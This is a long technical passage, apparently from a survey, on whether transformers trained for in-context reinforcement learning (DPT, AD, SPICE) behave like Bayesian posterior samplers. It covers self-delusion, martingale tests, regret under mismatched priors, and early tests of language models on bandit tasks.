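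Treating past actions as evidence is sensible when an expert chose many of the pulls. Lee and colleagues trained a variant, DPT-Exp, on contexts that mixed random pulls with varying shares of expert pulls of the best arm. They then tested it on new ready-made contexts in which the expert's share was 0, 50 or 100 per cent. DPT-Exp behaved much like the pessimistic rule that subtracts UCB's bonus, while the ordinary DPT still resembled Thompson sampling.

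The resemblance makes sense because both methods can avoid arms with few pulls, though for different reasons. The pessimistic rule avoids them because their averages are unreliable, while DPT-Exp can avoid them because an expert would have pulled a good arm more often. Lee and colleagues point out that DPT can learn from its training data how much to trust experts, whereas it is less clear how to build the right amount of trust into Thompson sampling.

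### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Treating past actions as evidence would mislead the network if it had to collect its own context. Suppose a network trained on the expert-biased contexts above starts with an empty record, picks B at random and gets no reward. A posterior sampler would now pull B with probability 1/3. The network instead treats its own random choice of B as an expert's, which triples B's odds, so it pulls B again with probability 0.6.

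Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's play. The model works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 0.5, and after the expert opens a box, it correctly predicts a prize.

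When the model has to choose, it samples a box from its own prediction, adds this choice to its context and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 0.5. Fitting the records better would not help, because in the records the chosen box always contains the prize.

The error comes from confusing two ways in which an action can enter the record. Observing someone else's action can reveal what that person knew. Intervening, which means setting the action oneself without that knowledge, reveals nothing about the hidden task. If θ is the task, a the action and o its result, the two updates are

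- observing: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Treating the action as an intervention, written do(a), removes the factor P(a | θ) and changes nothing else. An agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. Applying this rule requires knowing what causes what. If someone filled the boxes *after* the choice and always put the prize in the chosen one, predicting a prize there would be correct.

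Ortega and colleagues then simulated a bandit with five arms. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. They ran a model of this expert three times with each update rule, for 20 pulls per run. When the model treated its past pulls as observations, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three.

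The arithmetic explains the pattern, although six runs alone are weak evidence. Under the observing update, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A reward then multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a failure divides them by 3. A rewarded pull therefore multiplies the odds by 18, and even a failed pull doubles them. In one of the bad runs, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five rewards. Relative to an arm the model had never tried, these results multiply arm 3's odds by about 31 billion under the observing update but divide them by about 20,000 under the intervening update.

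### A remedy and its limits

Ortega and colleagues propose a way of training that they call counterfactual teaching. At each step,

1. the agent predicts what an expert who knows the task would do,
2. it samples its own action from that prediction, and this action enters its record,
3. the expert reveals what it would have done there, and the loss is −log of the probability that the agent gave to that action,
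4. the environment responds to the agent's action, not the expert's.

When the agent's record contains only actions chosen without knowledge of the task, the ideal network learns to predict the expert's action while treating past actions as interventions. Sampling from this prediction is Thompson sampling if the expert always acts optimally.

DPT's ordinary training has much the same form. The optimal action is the label and is kept out of the context, and the actions in a compliant context carry no hidden knowledge of the task. By Proposition 6.4, the agent doesn't need to collect the training contexts itself.

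Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough. If the agent picks a different action from the expert in the recording, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because it may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence. They left open how to learn an adaptive policy from such records.

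Their remedy also brings back the wandering in the corridor if it is applied at every move. If the agent's first step left is not evidence of anything, its next step is equally likely to go either way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Ortega and Braun's original 2010 rule redraws at every time step, and follows Strens in keeping each draw for longer. The training behind Theorem 1 keeps the agent committed to a draw without causing the delusion, because it treats the moves in the current episode's list as evidence of the draw but does not treat the actions in D as evidence of anything. The list affects only the agent's moves and starts empty in the next episode, so a wrong draw does not affect what the agent concludes about the task.

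Later work has mostly accepted this explanation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, repeats it along with the remedy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relates self-delusion to a familiar failure in imitation learning. When a driver brakes for a hazard, the brake light on the dashboard turns on, and a model that imitates the driver may learn to brake whenever the light is already on. In each case, something hidden from the model influences both the expert's action and another part of the record.

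*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tests a different remedy in a padlock game. Part of a 15-bit code is the same in every game and the rest is random. The model learns from experts who know the code and enter it correctly on the first try. When it plays, it sets the fixed bits correctly, guesses the others and carries on as if it had opened the lock. Fine-tuning the model on its own games reduced this delusion, as we should expect, since those games include wrong guesses after which the lock stays shut. Ortega and colleagues had warned that retraining a language model on its own text would only confirm its delusions. The two claims can both be true if that text contains no feedback from the world to correct the model.

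To treat its actions as interventions, a model must also tell them apart from other people's. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word and its self-generated version as entirely different symbols. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that language models trained further after pretraining implicitly recognise text from their own policy, and that their outputs become much less random when they do. This recognition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model could recognise its own words and still take them as evidence. The less random output could equally well be a sign that the model has committed to a plan.

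### When AD and DPT are exposed

An ideal AD network can safely condition on its own past actions if its context contains everything the source algorithm saw. The source learns about the task only through its history, so its actions reveal nothing beyond what that history shows. Chen and colleagues describe AD more generally as Bayesian imitation, in which the network infers the policy the source had reached at that stage of training. This inference becomes risky when the source's policy reflects experience missing from the context.

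Laskin and colleagues' training histories had this gap, because each recorded one A3C actor and left out the experience of the others that shared its policy. An actor could head straight for the goal before its own history contained any reward, so its actions carried information about the task. Short contexts and thinned histories have the same effect. The gap probably helped AD learn faster than its source, but it also encouraged the network to rely too heavily on its own past actions as evidence.

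AD still improved reliably in the Dark environments, perhaps because the rewards there leave little doubt about the task. Ortega and colleagues expect delusion to have a negligible effect when observations are informative enough about the task. In Dark Room, one visit to an empty square shows that the goal isn't there, regardless of what the agent's earlier moves suggested. In Ortega and colleagues' bandit, a single failure was weaker evidence than the expert's choice. Delusion should therefore harm AD most when rewards are noisy and the context omits much of the information the source algorithm had.

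In the ideal case, DPT is safe with contexts that come from random actions or are complete records of a learning algorithm. The order of those records also matters, because in a shuffled Thompson sampler's history, ten pulls of A might appear before the rewards that prompted them. In their basic bandit experiments, Lee and colleagues shuffled the random contexts but kept the Thompson sampler's contexts in order.

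In DPT's Dark Room experiment with PPO's records, the actions could also reveal the goal, though less obviously. PPO is compliant over its whole history, but each context held only 100 steps from a run of 1,000 episodes, and a late episode would show the agent walking to a goal it had found long before. DPT still performed about as well as when it trained on random contexts, but this was again a room where a single reward identifies the goal. Contexts from an outright expert carry the greatest risk. A network trained on them can use an expert's record well offline, but online it starts without one and may come to treat its own first guesses as an expert's actions.

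## Do trained models pass the tests a posterior sampler must pass?

A posterior sampler's action probabilities must obey certain rules whatever its prior, so researchers can test a trained transformer without knowing which prior it might have learned. Chen and colleagues derived two such rules and tested three kinds of small transformer against them. All three failed, so they are not exact posterior samplers. It is much less clear how far they are from exact posterior sampling, and a perfectly trained network would also have failed some of the tests.

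### A definition based on behaviour

Chen and colleagues count a transformer as a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks and some decision rule K reproduce its action probabilities for every context D:

π(a | D) = Σ K(a | θ) P(θ | D).

The sum runs over tasks θ, P(θ | D) is the posterior, and K(a | θ) is the probability that an agent chooses action a if it believes θ is the true task. K must not depend on the context. Like DPT's theorem, the definition concerns only the network's behaviour.

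The formula describes Thompson sampling if K always picks the best action for θ, and imitation of a demonstrator if K is that demonstrator's policy in θ. The definition also covers a network that ignores its context and picks arms at random, since K can be the same for every task. It excludes most Bayes-optimal agents, because their choices depend on the whole posterior and on the number of pulls left.

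### Same evidence, same probabilities

A posterior sampler's action probabilities depend on the context only through the posterior, so they must be the same for any two contexts that give the same posterior. In a Bernoulli bandit, each arm's counts of successes and failures are a sufficient statistic, so reordering the pulls, each with its reward, must not change the action probabilities.

In a Gaussian bandit, each arm's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and known variance σ². Each reward r contributes a factor of exp[−(r − μ)²/2σ²] to the likelihood. The square expands to r² − 2rμ + μ², and the r² term cancels in Bayes' rule because it is the same for every μ. The posterior therefore depends on the data only through the arm's number of pulls and total reward, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 provide the same evidence about μ as two rewards of 0.5. In a linear bandit, the posterior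 depends on the same counts and totals, combined through the arms' features.

These results rest on assumptions about the rewards. Order is irrelevant only if an arm's rewards do not depend on what happened earlier. An agent that thought the success rates might change would have good reason to treat ten failures followed by ten successes differently from the reverse. Summary statistics can replace the individual rewards only for certain distributions, such as the normal distribution with known variance.

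### No expected drift

A Bayesian agent cannot expect further evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. If it expected the evidence to raise the probability that B is better, it should already have raised that probability. The action probability π(a | D) is the average of K(a | θ) over the posterior. The posterior after more pulls, averaged over their possible outcomes, equals the present posterior, so the average action probability must also stay the same.

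To test this, researchers simulate further pulls by sampling actions and rewards from the network's own predictions and adding them to its context. The network then gives new action probabilities. For a posterior sampler, the average of these probabilities over many simulated continuations must equal the probabilities before the simulation. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

In the example with two arms, A has succeeded on both of its pulls, B is untried, and a Thompson sampler with uniform priors pulls B with probability 0.25. If the sampler simulates another pull of A, that pull succeeds with probability 0.75, which lowers the probability of pulling B to 0.20, and fails with probability 0.25, which raises it to 0.40. The average is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25. If it simulates a pull of B instead, success and failure are equally likely and lead to probabilities of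 0.40 and 0.10, which also average 0.25.

A greedy agent breaks this rule. Its current probability of choosing B is zero, but some imagined runs of failures would make it switch to B, so its average future probability of choosing B is above zero. A Bayes-optimal agent can also break the rule. In the task with an action that reveals the good arm, it takes that action first with probability one and never takes it again. Drift is therefore evidence against posterior sampling in particular, and an agent can drift even when its beliefs about the task are correct.

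### Three networks, nearly all tests failed

DPT predicts only actions, so it can't simulate rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the optimal arm and that arm's reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in histories produced by Thompson sampling, so it resembles AD with reward prediction added. Chen and colleagues did not test AD itself.

All three networks followed the GPT-2 design, with four layers, four attention heads and 32 numbers per position. The Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits had five arms and up to 500 pulls, and training used 80,000 bandits of each type. The linear bandits had ten arms and up to 200 pulls, and training used 800,000 of them.

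For the first rule, the researchers drew 5,000 new bandits with one context each and compared a network's action probabilities before and after a change that preserved the sufficient statistic. They used two such changes:

- *sorting* arranges the pulls from the lowest reward to the highest,
- *replacement* substitutes each arm's average reward plus random noise for its actual rewards, with the noise adjusted so that the average stays the same.

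The test checks whether the average difference is zero for every arm. The researchers chose it over a test of exact equality, which a model would fail if there were any discrepancy, however small.

To test the second rule, they took one starting context in each setting and had the network continue it 5,000 times, adding 50 to 450 pulls each time.

At the 5 per cent level, the networks failed all 168 tests of the first rule. DPT′ failed all 80 drift tests and GDPT failed 78 of 80. The two that GDPT passed (p = 0.099 and p = 0.094) both involved Bernoulli bandits and contexts that GDPT had collected itself. Many of the other p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

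This was hard to see from performance. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, and DPT′ chose arms that were almost as good when given a ready-made context.

Sensitivity to order was an obvious possible cause of the violations, because these networks used learned positional encodings. The original DPT had no positional encodings, but its one-directional attention could still make order matter. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ for Gaussian bandits so that order could not affect them. They removed the positional encodings, let every position attend to every other, put the records into a standard order and averaged the results. Sorting then changed nothing, as the design guaranteed, but both networks still failed every replacement test and DPT′ still failed every drift test. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main cause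 of the violations.

### From p-values to the size of the violations

A tiny p-value means that an average difference of exactly zero is implausible. With 5,000 contexts, that can be true of a very small difference. The test statistic is

T² = N d²,

where N is the number of contexts and d is the average shift in action probabilities divided by its standard deviation across contexts, for whichever combination of arms makes this ratio largest. Chen and colleagues do not report d, but it follows from their p-values:

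| Network and test | p-value | d |
|---|---|---|
| GDPT, Bernoulli, drift over 100 pulls from its own context of 50 | 0.099 | 0.04 |
| DPT, linear, replacement in its own contexts of 25 pulls | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |
| DPT, Bernoulli, sorting of its own contexts of 50 pulls | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.27 |
| DPT, Gaussian, sorting of ready-made contexts of 100 pulls | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 0.32 |
| DPT, Gaussian, replacement in ready-made contexts of 500 pulls | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | above 0.53 |

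With five arms, chance alone produces a d of about 0.03, and the test rejects anything above 0.044. In an experiment with only 500 contexts, the d in the second row would give an unremarkable p-value of about 0.96. A shift of half a standard deviation is clearly systematic.

Even so, d does not give a difference in probability. Each arm's average shift is at most d times the standard deviation of that arm's differences. If those differences are typically one percentage point, a d of 0.5 means an average shift of at most half a point. If they are typically 20 points, the average shift could be as large as ten points. The p-values are the same in both cases.

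Averaging can also hide violations. A network that raised B's probability by 0.3 in half of the sorted contexts and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half would have an average shift of zero and probably pass. The tests can therefore make the networks look better or worse than they are.

Total variation distance is a more useful measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so the distance between (0.75, 0.25) and (0.70, 0.30) is 0.05. Chen and colleagues use it to compare each network with Thompson sampling and report that it stays above zero for DPT′ and GDPT in Gaussian bandits, even when performance is about equal. They do not use it to compare a network's own probabilities before and after sorting or replacement, which would have measured the violations directly.

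The comparison with Thompson sampling has a further problem in Gaussian bandits, where the two methods may use different priors. The arms' means are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so an ideal DPT uses a uniform prior. Gaussian Thompson sampling normally uses a normal prior. Chen and colleagues do not state which prior they used, but the original DPT experiments used a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the uniform one. Suppose there are two arms, one known to average 0.8 and the other untried. The untried arm is better with probability 0.20 under the uniform prior and about 0.15 under the normal one. A perfect DPT would then be at a distance of about 0.05 from this Thompson sampler, so a distance above zero is not evidence against DPT.

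### Contexts unlike any in training

The replacement test makes rewards noisier than it needs to. Its noise is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, while rewards in training had a standard deviation of 0.3. About 40% of the replacement rewards are more than 0.6 from their arm's average, compared with fewer than 5% of rewards in training.

An exact posterior sampler that knew the noise level would ignore the extra spread, because the totals are unchanged. But DPT's training data had no examples from which it could learn to do this. An agent that was unsure of the noise level could be right to react, since more scattered rewards would make each average less reliable. Noise between −0.52 and 0.52 would have been a fairer test, because it would have matched the spread in training. The order-blind DPT failed only replacement tests, so its failures may be due only to unfamiliar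 noise.

Contexts sorted by reward are also rare in training. In a Gaussian bandit with random pulls, 50 rewards arrive in ascending order with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵, so errors on such contexts add almost nothing to the training loss.

Chen and colleagues used such contexts because their test averages signed differences. If the pulls are already in random order, shuffling them again gives contexts with the same distribution, so the average difference is zero however sensitive the network is to order. The test therefore requires a change that alters the distribution of contexts. If the researchers had averaged the absolute differences instead, ordinary shuffles and ordinary noise would have been enough.

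The failures are evidence against the assumption behind DPT's theorem that the model fits exactly on every possible context. They don't show how closely DPT follows the posterior on typical contexts.

### Would an exact network drift?

The drift rule holds only if the imagined rewards come from the same beliefs as the actions. Chen and colleagues state that both of their variants meet this condition, but DPT′ does not. Its training labels are the rewards of *optimal* arms, so its imagined rewards are as high as the best arm's, whichever arm it picks.

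In the two-arm example, A's expected reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, but the better arm's is 0.8, whichever arm that is. A perfectly trained DPT′ would imagine a payment with probability 0.8 whichever arm it picked. It would pick A with probability 0.75, after which B's share would average 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24. It would pick B with probability 0.25, after which B's share would average 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34. After one imagined pull, B's share would rise on average from 0.25 to 0.265.

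The exact version of DPT′ therefore drifts, and a test with 5,000 continuations could easily detect such drift. So neither the 80 failures nor the drift failures of the order-blind version are evidence that the trained network falls short of exact inference.

GDPT is a better candidate because it learns from the rewards of the arms that Thompson sampling pulled. In Gaussian bandits, however, its action and reward predictions may rest on different priors. The actions in its training data come from a sampler that probably used a normal prior, while the rewards come from arms with uniformly distributed means. An ideal GDPT would reproduce both, so it could drift. GDPT would also have to match each imagined reward to the arm it had just sampled. If it ignored the arm when predicting the reward, B's share in the example would rise from 0.25 to about 0.27.

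The Bernoulli bandits come closest to a clean test, provided that the Thompson sampler used the same uniform prior as the tasks. GDPT failed 28 of 30 drift tests on these bandits, although d was only 0.04 to 0.07 for starting contexts of 50 pulls. Thirteen of the 15 tests that started from GDPT's own contexts were individually significant, but only eight would remain so after a standard correction for running 15 tests.

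For starting contexts of 400 pulls, d was above 0.53. A value this large may not mean a serious violation. Action probabilities hardly move so late in a run, so their standard deviation could be very small, and then a drift of a fraction of a percentage point would produce a large d. Each result also concerns only one starting context. The 5,000 continuations measure GDPT's drift from that context very precisely, but they can't establish how much it drifts from a typical one.

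### Language models and a Bayesian yardstick

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) inspired the drift test. It describes a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have been treated. The company uses a language model to fill in the other 50 results, then uses the completed trials to decide whether to stop early. If the model's average prediction changes as it fills in results, the generated results are affecting its predictions as if they were real data. Its prediction for a patient can then depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

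Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, sequences of coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution or short patient records. They also ran an exact Bayesian model through the same sampling procedure and checked whether the language models' results fell within the range it produced. This control accounts for the randomness of the sampling and would have shown if even an exact model failed the test. Chen and colleagues had no such control. If they had run an exact DPT′ through their procedure, they would have seen it drift.

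Falck and colleagues also kept the continuations short, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step, about 22 per cent of 25-step continuations will contain at least one error, compared with about 99 per cent of 450-step continuations, the longest that Chen and colleagues used.

With 50 observed tosses and 25 imagined ones, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 imagined tosses, deviations became more frequent. Most models drifted clearly on the normally distributed numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted on the patient records.

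Falck and colleagues separately tested whether the models' uncertainty fell at the Bayesian rate as they saw more tosses. It fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but closer to the Bayesian rate in the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. However, the models are several generations old, and nobody had trained them specifically on such sequences. The results are therefore only weak evidence about a network like DPT, which trains on the distribution of tasks it will face.

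Their more useful argument is that a violation is harmless if it leaves the quantities people need from the model approximately intact. The error in the posterior mean only has to become negligible as data accumulate. The error in the posterior variance has to be much smaller than 1/n after n observations, because the variance itself is of order 1/n. After 50 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the variance is about 0.005, so an error of 0.005 would be trivial in the mean but as large as the variance itself.

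### A bound on the distance from exact inference

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* takes the size of the error as its subject. It studies regression, where a network sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must predict the output for a new input. Under squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean, and the expected error of any predictor M is the sum of two parts. One is the posterior variance, which no predictor can avoid. The other is the Bayes gap,

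average of [M(context) − posterior mean]²,

which is zero only if the network matches the Bayesian prediction on practically every context that can occur.

For a simplified transformer that gives every example in its context equal weight, the paper proves that the expected gap is at most of order

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

up to logarithmic factors. N is the number of training sequences, p is their length and m is the number of features that the network computes from each example. Here d is the number of dimensions of an example, and α describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the context. More features improve the network's best possible approximation but require more data to train. If m grows at a suitable rate as the data increase, the bound tends to zero.

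The experiments used a standard GPT-2 design and tasks simple enough for the exact answer to be computed. A formula using both N and p explained 91 per cent of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas using only N or only p explained 3 per cent or less.

Despite their titles, this paper and the one by Chen and colleagues are compatible. The gap between DPT and posterior sampling can shrink towards zero without reaching it, and a test with enough contexts will detect any average shift that remains. DPT might therefore get much closer to posterior sampling when trained on ten times as many bandits and still fail every test.

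The regression results don't carry over directly to bandits, because the networks predicted numbers from examples they were given and never had to act on their predictions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* also shows that when inputs come from a different distribution than in training, the gap can change by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions. The theorem assumes that the noise stays the same, so it doesn't cover cases where replacement makes rewards more scattered.

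### How much an approximation can carry

How large an error matters depends on what one wants to conclude from posterior sampling. Suppose a network follows the posterior except that it always gives an extra 0.02 of probability to an arm whose average reward is 0.2 below the best. This adds 0.004 to the regret of each pull, or 2 over 500 pulls. In Duan and colleagues' bandits with five arms and 500 pulls, Thompson sampling's regret was about 15, so the network's regret would be similar. If the two arms were equally good, the error would add no regret, however large it was.

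Over a million pulls, the same error would add 4,000 to the regret. The regret per pull of exact Thompson sampling tends to zero, but a network with a constant error loses 0.004 on every pull. The long-run regret bounds of posterior sampling therefore apply to DPT only if its errors shrink as its context grows. Chen and colleagues found significant violations at every context length up to 500 pulls, but their p-values don't show whether the errors in probability were shrinking.

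The extra 0.02 also matters more to anyone inferring the network's beliefs from its choices. If it raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.27, the choices still indicate considerable doubt about which arm is better. But if it raises a probability from 0.002 to 0.022, the network explores eleven times as often as its evidence justifies, and a small fixed tendency to vary its choices would produce the same behavior.

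## How far the behaviour extends beyond the training tasks, and to language models

A network could match posterior sampling on every task like those in its training and still fail on an unfamiliar one. An exact posterior sampler can also fail on unfamiliar tasks, because evidence only shifts probability among tasks that have nonzero prior probability. A transformer's prior comes from its training tasks, so we need to know what exact inference would do when the true task is rare in or missing from training, and whether trained networks do the same.

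### A true task with little or no prior probability

Suppose arm A gives a reward with a known probability of 0.6. The prior assigns probability 0.999 to a reward rate of 0.3 for arm B and probability 0.001 to a rate of 0.8, and the true rate is 0.8. If the context holds 20 pulls of B with 16 rewards, the probability of the higher rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.98, so a posterior sampler recovers easily from the misleading prior. A sampler that starts with an empty context must collect those pulls itself, and it pulls B only when it happens to draw the higher rate. It takes about 1,000 pulls on average to try B for the first time, which adds about 200 to its regret. If that pull gives a reward, the next pull of B takes about 375 more on average.

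If B's rate were 0.8 in every test task, the mismatch factor C in Lee and colleagues' regret bound for DPT would be 1,000.

If the true task has zero prior probability, the posterior concentrates on the tasks that best fit the data as evidence accumulates. Suppose B's true reward rate is 0.8. If the prior allowed B only the rates 0.3 and 0.7, many pulls would lead the sampler to 0.7, and it would correctly choose B. If the prior allowed only 0.3 and 0.5, the sampler would choose A forever, however often B had produced a reward in the context. If the context contains an event that is impossible in every task the prior allows, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined.

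### DPT with new noise, new rewards and new dynamics

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on bandits whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, then changed the noise without retraining. Measured by regret, DPT held up about as well as Thompson sampling, which was given the correct noise level. DPT also did well, both offline and online, when rewards were 0 or 1 instead of normally distributed.

These are mild tests, because an exact sampler with the wrong noise level would probably pass them too. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.5 and the sampler assumes 0.3. It then counts each reward as if it were 2.8 rewards (0.25/0.09). Its posterior is too narrow, so it stops exploring somewhat early, but its estimates still approach the right averages. Rewards of 0 or 1 are no noisier, since their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and it is exactly 0.3 for an arm that gives a 1 on 90 per cent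 of pulls. Low regret also doesn't show that the action probabilities stayed right. In Chen and colleagues' replacement test, which scattered the rewards in a similar way, DPT's probabilities shifted.

The shuffled version of Dark Room is a harder test for exact inference. There are 120 ways to assign five effects to five actions, and Lee and colleagues kept 20 of them out of training. A sampler whose prior covered only the training assignments would soon see a combination of moves that none of them allows, and Bayes' rule would give no posterior. DPT nevertheless identified all 20, and online it reached near-optimal returns within one episode of identifying the new assignment. It had probably learned to infer each action's effect separately, which works for any assignment.

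In another variant, Dark Room had only three tasks. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on expert demonstrations of two of them, then tested it on the third with only demonstrations of the first two as context. DPT combined parts of the demonstrated routes into a path to the new goal. Lee and colleagues present this as an example and do not say how often it happens.

In the ordinary Dark Room, AD and RL² also did about as well online on held-out goals as on training goals. The three methods have different training objectives, so handling a new goal can't require DPT's labels. The held-out goals were scattered among the training goals, so a network could succeed by treating neighbouring squares alike. Changing which tasks are *common* can hurt performance more, as it did for RL² in the bandit with odd and even arms.

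### How many training tasks it takes

If a network trains many times on a fixed set of tasks, its training loss is lowest when its prior covers only those tasks. A network that can reach new goals has therefore fitted its training data slightly worse than a network that memorised it perfectly. How much worse depends on how much of the task space the training set covers.

When the context reveals nothing about the goal in the 100-square Dark Room, a network could spread its belief over all 100 squares or over only the training goals. Compared with the narrower belief, the broader one adds at most ln(100/80), or 0.22, to the loss with 80 training goals, and at most ln(100/10), or 2.3, with ten. The real difference is usually smaller because the loss concerns actions rather than goals. Training on 80 goals therefore does little to discourage the broader belief, but training on ten could discourage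 it strongly.

AD's results in Key-to-Door fit this pattern, since its best networks were trained on more than a thousand tasks. But DPT has a different training objective, so it may need more tasks or fewer.

Lee and colleagues suggest that more diverse training tasks could help DPT generalise, but their experiments don't show how many different tasks it needs. Their test with a tenth of the Dark Room data tested the effect of using fewer examples, not fewer tasks. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of distinct goals while keeping the number of examples fixed.

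In the bandit experiments, almost every example came from a different task, so memorising was much less of a risk. The 100,000 five-armed bandits are enough for a grid with ten values per arm, which puts neighbouring bandits roughly 0.1 apart. A sampler that had memorised them would settle on the training bandit nearest to the true one. It could then pick the wrong arm when the best two were within about 0.1 of each other, but each such mistake would add less than 0.1 to its regret. DPT's low regret is therefore weak evidence that it had learned a smooth prior.

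### A learned prior that evidence can overrule

Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, address a different mismatch, in which the training data come from poor play. Their method, SPICE, learns a prior from training but updates it with an explicit formula. A transformer with seven output heads gives seven estimates of each action's value, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. The average of the seven is the prior mean μ₀, and their variance v₀ measures how uncertain the prior is. Rewards from the context then update the prior. In a bandit, an arm with n pulls and average reward x has

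posterior mean = (Nμ₀ + nx)/(N + n), posterior variance = σ²/(N + n),

where σ² is the variance of the rewards and N = σ²/v₀. The prior therefore counts as N imaginary pulls. If N is 3, the prior mean is 0.4 and seven real pulls average 0.9, the posterior mean is 0.75. In tasks with several states, SPICE gives more weight to past steps whose states resemble the current one.

Offline, SPICE takes the action with the highest posterior mean. Online, it uses a version of UCB, which adds a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to each mean and takes the action with the highest sum. So it has a posterior over each action's value but doesn't sample from it.

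The formula avoids the problem of zero prior probability because a normal distribution does not rule out any value. In their Darkroom experiments, Berkes and colleagues also set σ² to 0.09 and kept v₀ at or above 0.01, so the prior could never carry more weight than nine observations.

SPICE's regret in bandits provably grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls, with a bad prior adding a constant. For each inferior arm, the stated part of this constant is 4N times the error in the prior mean, so an error of 0.5 with N = 9 would add 18.

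Underestimating the *best* arm can cause far more regret. Suppose that the best arm's true average is 0.9, its prior mean is 0.2 with N = 9, and a well-tested rival averages 0.7. With σ = 0.3, the theorem's bonus for the untried arm is 0.1√(2 ln t) after t pulls. SPICE doesn't try the arm until this bonus reaches 0.5, which takes about 270,000 pulls and adds about 54,000 to the regret. The theorem still holds, because the wait doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on playing and so is covered by an unspecified constant. If the bonus is instead a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, as in the experiments, SPICE might never try the arm. Like the Thompson sampler above, SPICE is therefore vulnerable to a prior that is confidently wrong about the best arm, because it doesn't collect the evidence that would correct the prior.

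For tasks with several steps, Berkes and colleagues again describe the regret added by a bad prior as constant, but their proof treats the total number of steps as a constant. In an intermediate line of the proof, the added regret grows logarithmically. This would still be small next to the rest of their regret bound, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

### What happened when the labels were bad

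In their main bandit test, Berkes and colleagues trained DPT and SPICE on five-armed bandits, with random arms as the training labels. Over 500 pulls in each of 200 new bandits, SPICE's regret was the lowest of the learned methods and stayed close to UCB's, while DPT's was far higher.

DPT's failure follows from its training objective. The labelled arm was also the one that the data-collecting policy favoured, so an ideal DPT would learn to choose the arm that appears most often in the context, regardless of its rewards. On average, this does no better than choosing an arm at random. The best of five arms has an average reward of 5/6 and a random arm 1/2, so over 500 pulls DPT would earn about 167 less than if it always pulled the best arm. The result shows how much DPT depends on its labels, but it doesn't test whether DPT samples from a posterior when the labels are optimal.

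SPICE's success in this test also provides little evidence about its learned prior, because UCB did about as well without any training. The arms' average rewards were independent and uniformly distributed, so there was hardly anything useful to learn about them in training.

A second test used 20 arms and labels that were optimal 80 per cent of the time. DPT was now competitive offline, but its online regret still grew almost linearly. The mix of optimal and other labels can explain the difference. For each arm, the ideal output is 0.8 times the posterior probability that the arm is best plus 0.2 times the probability that the data-collecting policy would pull it. Offline, DPT takes the most probable arm, so the second term rarely affects its choice. Online, it samples from the output, so up to a fifth of its pulls can go to arms for reasons unrelated to reward.

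In Darkroom, the labels were the last actions of random walks. DPT earned almost nothing in rooms with new goals, while SPICE's regret soon levelled off. Berkes and colleagues also trained versions of SPICE that gave extra weight to particular training examples. After 100 steps, cumulative regret was 76 for DPT, about 24 for the version of SPICE that emphasised examples on which the seven heads disagreed, 54 for the version that corrected for the data-collecting policy, and 71 for the version that emphasised high-value actions.

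The difficulty of this task is unclear because the main text describes a grid with a reward only at the goal, while the appendix describes a continuous room where rewards rise smoothly towards the goal. In the continuous room, every step gives a clue to the goal's direction, so an agent needs much less exploration.

### Language models in a bandit

DPT, AD and SPICE were all trained on decision problems. Large language models are trained mainly on text, which contains descriptions of bandit algorithms but few long records of anyone playing a bandit. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models explore anyway, without further training. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, so the results do not establish limits on current models.

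In the main problem, one of five arms paid with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. At each step, the model received a description of the problem and the history so far, and named its next arm. The researchers varied five features of the prompt, which makes 32 designs:

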